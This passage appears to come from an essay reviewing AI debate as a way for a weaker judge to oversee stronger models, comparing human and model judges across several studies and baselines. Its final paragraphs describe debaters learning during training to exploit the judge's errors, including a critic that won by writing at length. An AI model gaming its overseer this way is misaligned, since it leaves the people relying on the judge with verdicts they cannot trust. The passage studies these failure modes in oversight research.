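Debate most easily improves a judge's accuracy when the judge lacks a fact that a debater can supply. This may explain why people improved in Carro and colleagues' study and most models did not. All the models in the table above except Gemma started at about 85 per cent accuracy or more, probably because they knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had little room to improve. By contrast, a judge answering questions about a story it hasn't read starts near 50 per cent.

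An unskilled judge still needs to be able to follow the argument. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them, and Gemma too weak to evaluate their arguments. This explanation is tentative because Carro and colleagues didn't vary the difference in ability by itself. Human judges also fit it poorly, unless they can follow arguments that small models cannot.

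Judges' beliefs further complicate the comparison between models and people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) concluded that debate is promising for contested topics. According to Carro and colleagues, model judges with assigned personas did better than people in that study, but the models with assigned beliefs in Carro and colleagues' own study ended up about as accurate as people. Telling a model to hold a belief may affect it differently from how a long-held belief affects a person.

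How well debate compares also depends on the baseline. In the story experiments, the consultancy baseline was easy to beat because the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues let the proposer defend its own solution, and Kenton and colleagues let the generator choose its own answer, so debate had a stronger baseline to beat in both cases.

An experiment without training measures how well a judge evaluates ordinary arguments. During training, the generator learns to exploit the judge's errors, so a judge that starts out reliable may not stay reliable. The critic can counter this, but it also learns to exploit the judge. A test with untrained models can therefore underestimate debate's advantage over a single learner, because the single learner has not yet learned to exploit the judge. It can also overestimate that advantage, because the critic has not yet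 learned to exploit the judge either.

Elasky and colleagues propose checking before deployment whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Debate training would require repeating that check as the players learn. Kenton and colleagues' critic could learn to recognise wrong answers, but without a word limit it won by writing at length. A check made before training would have missed that.
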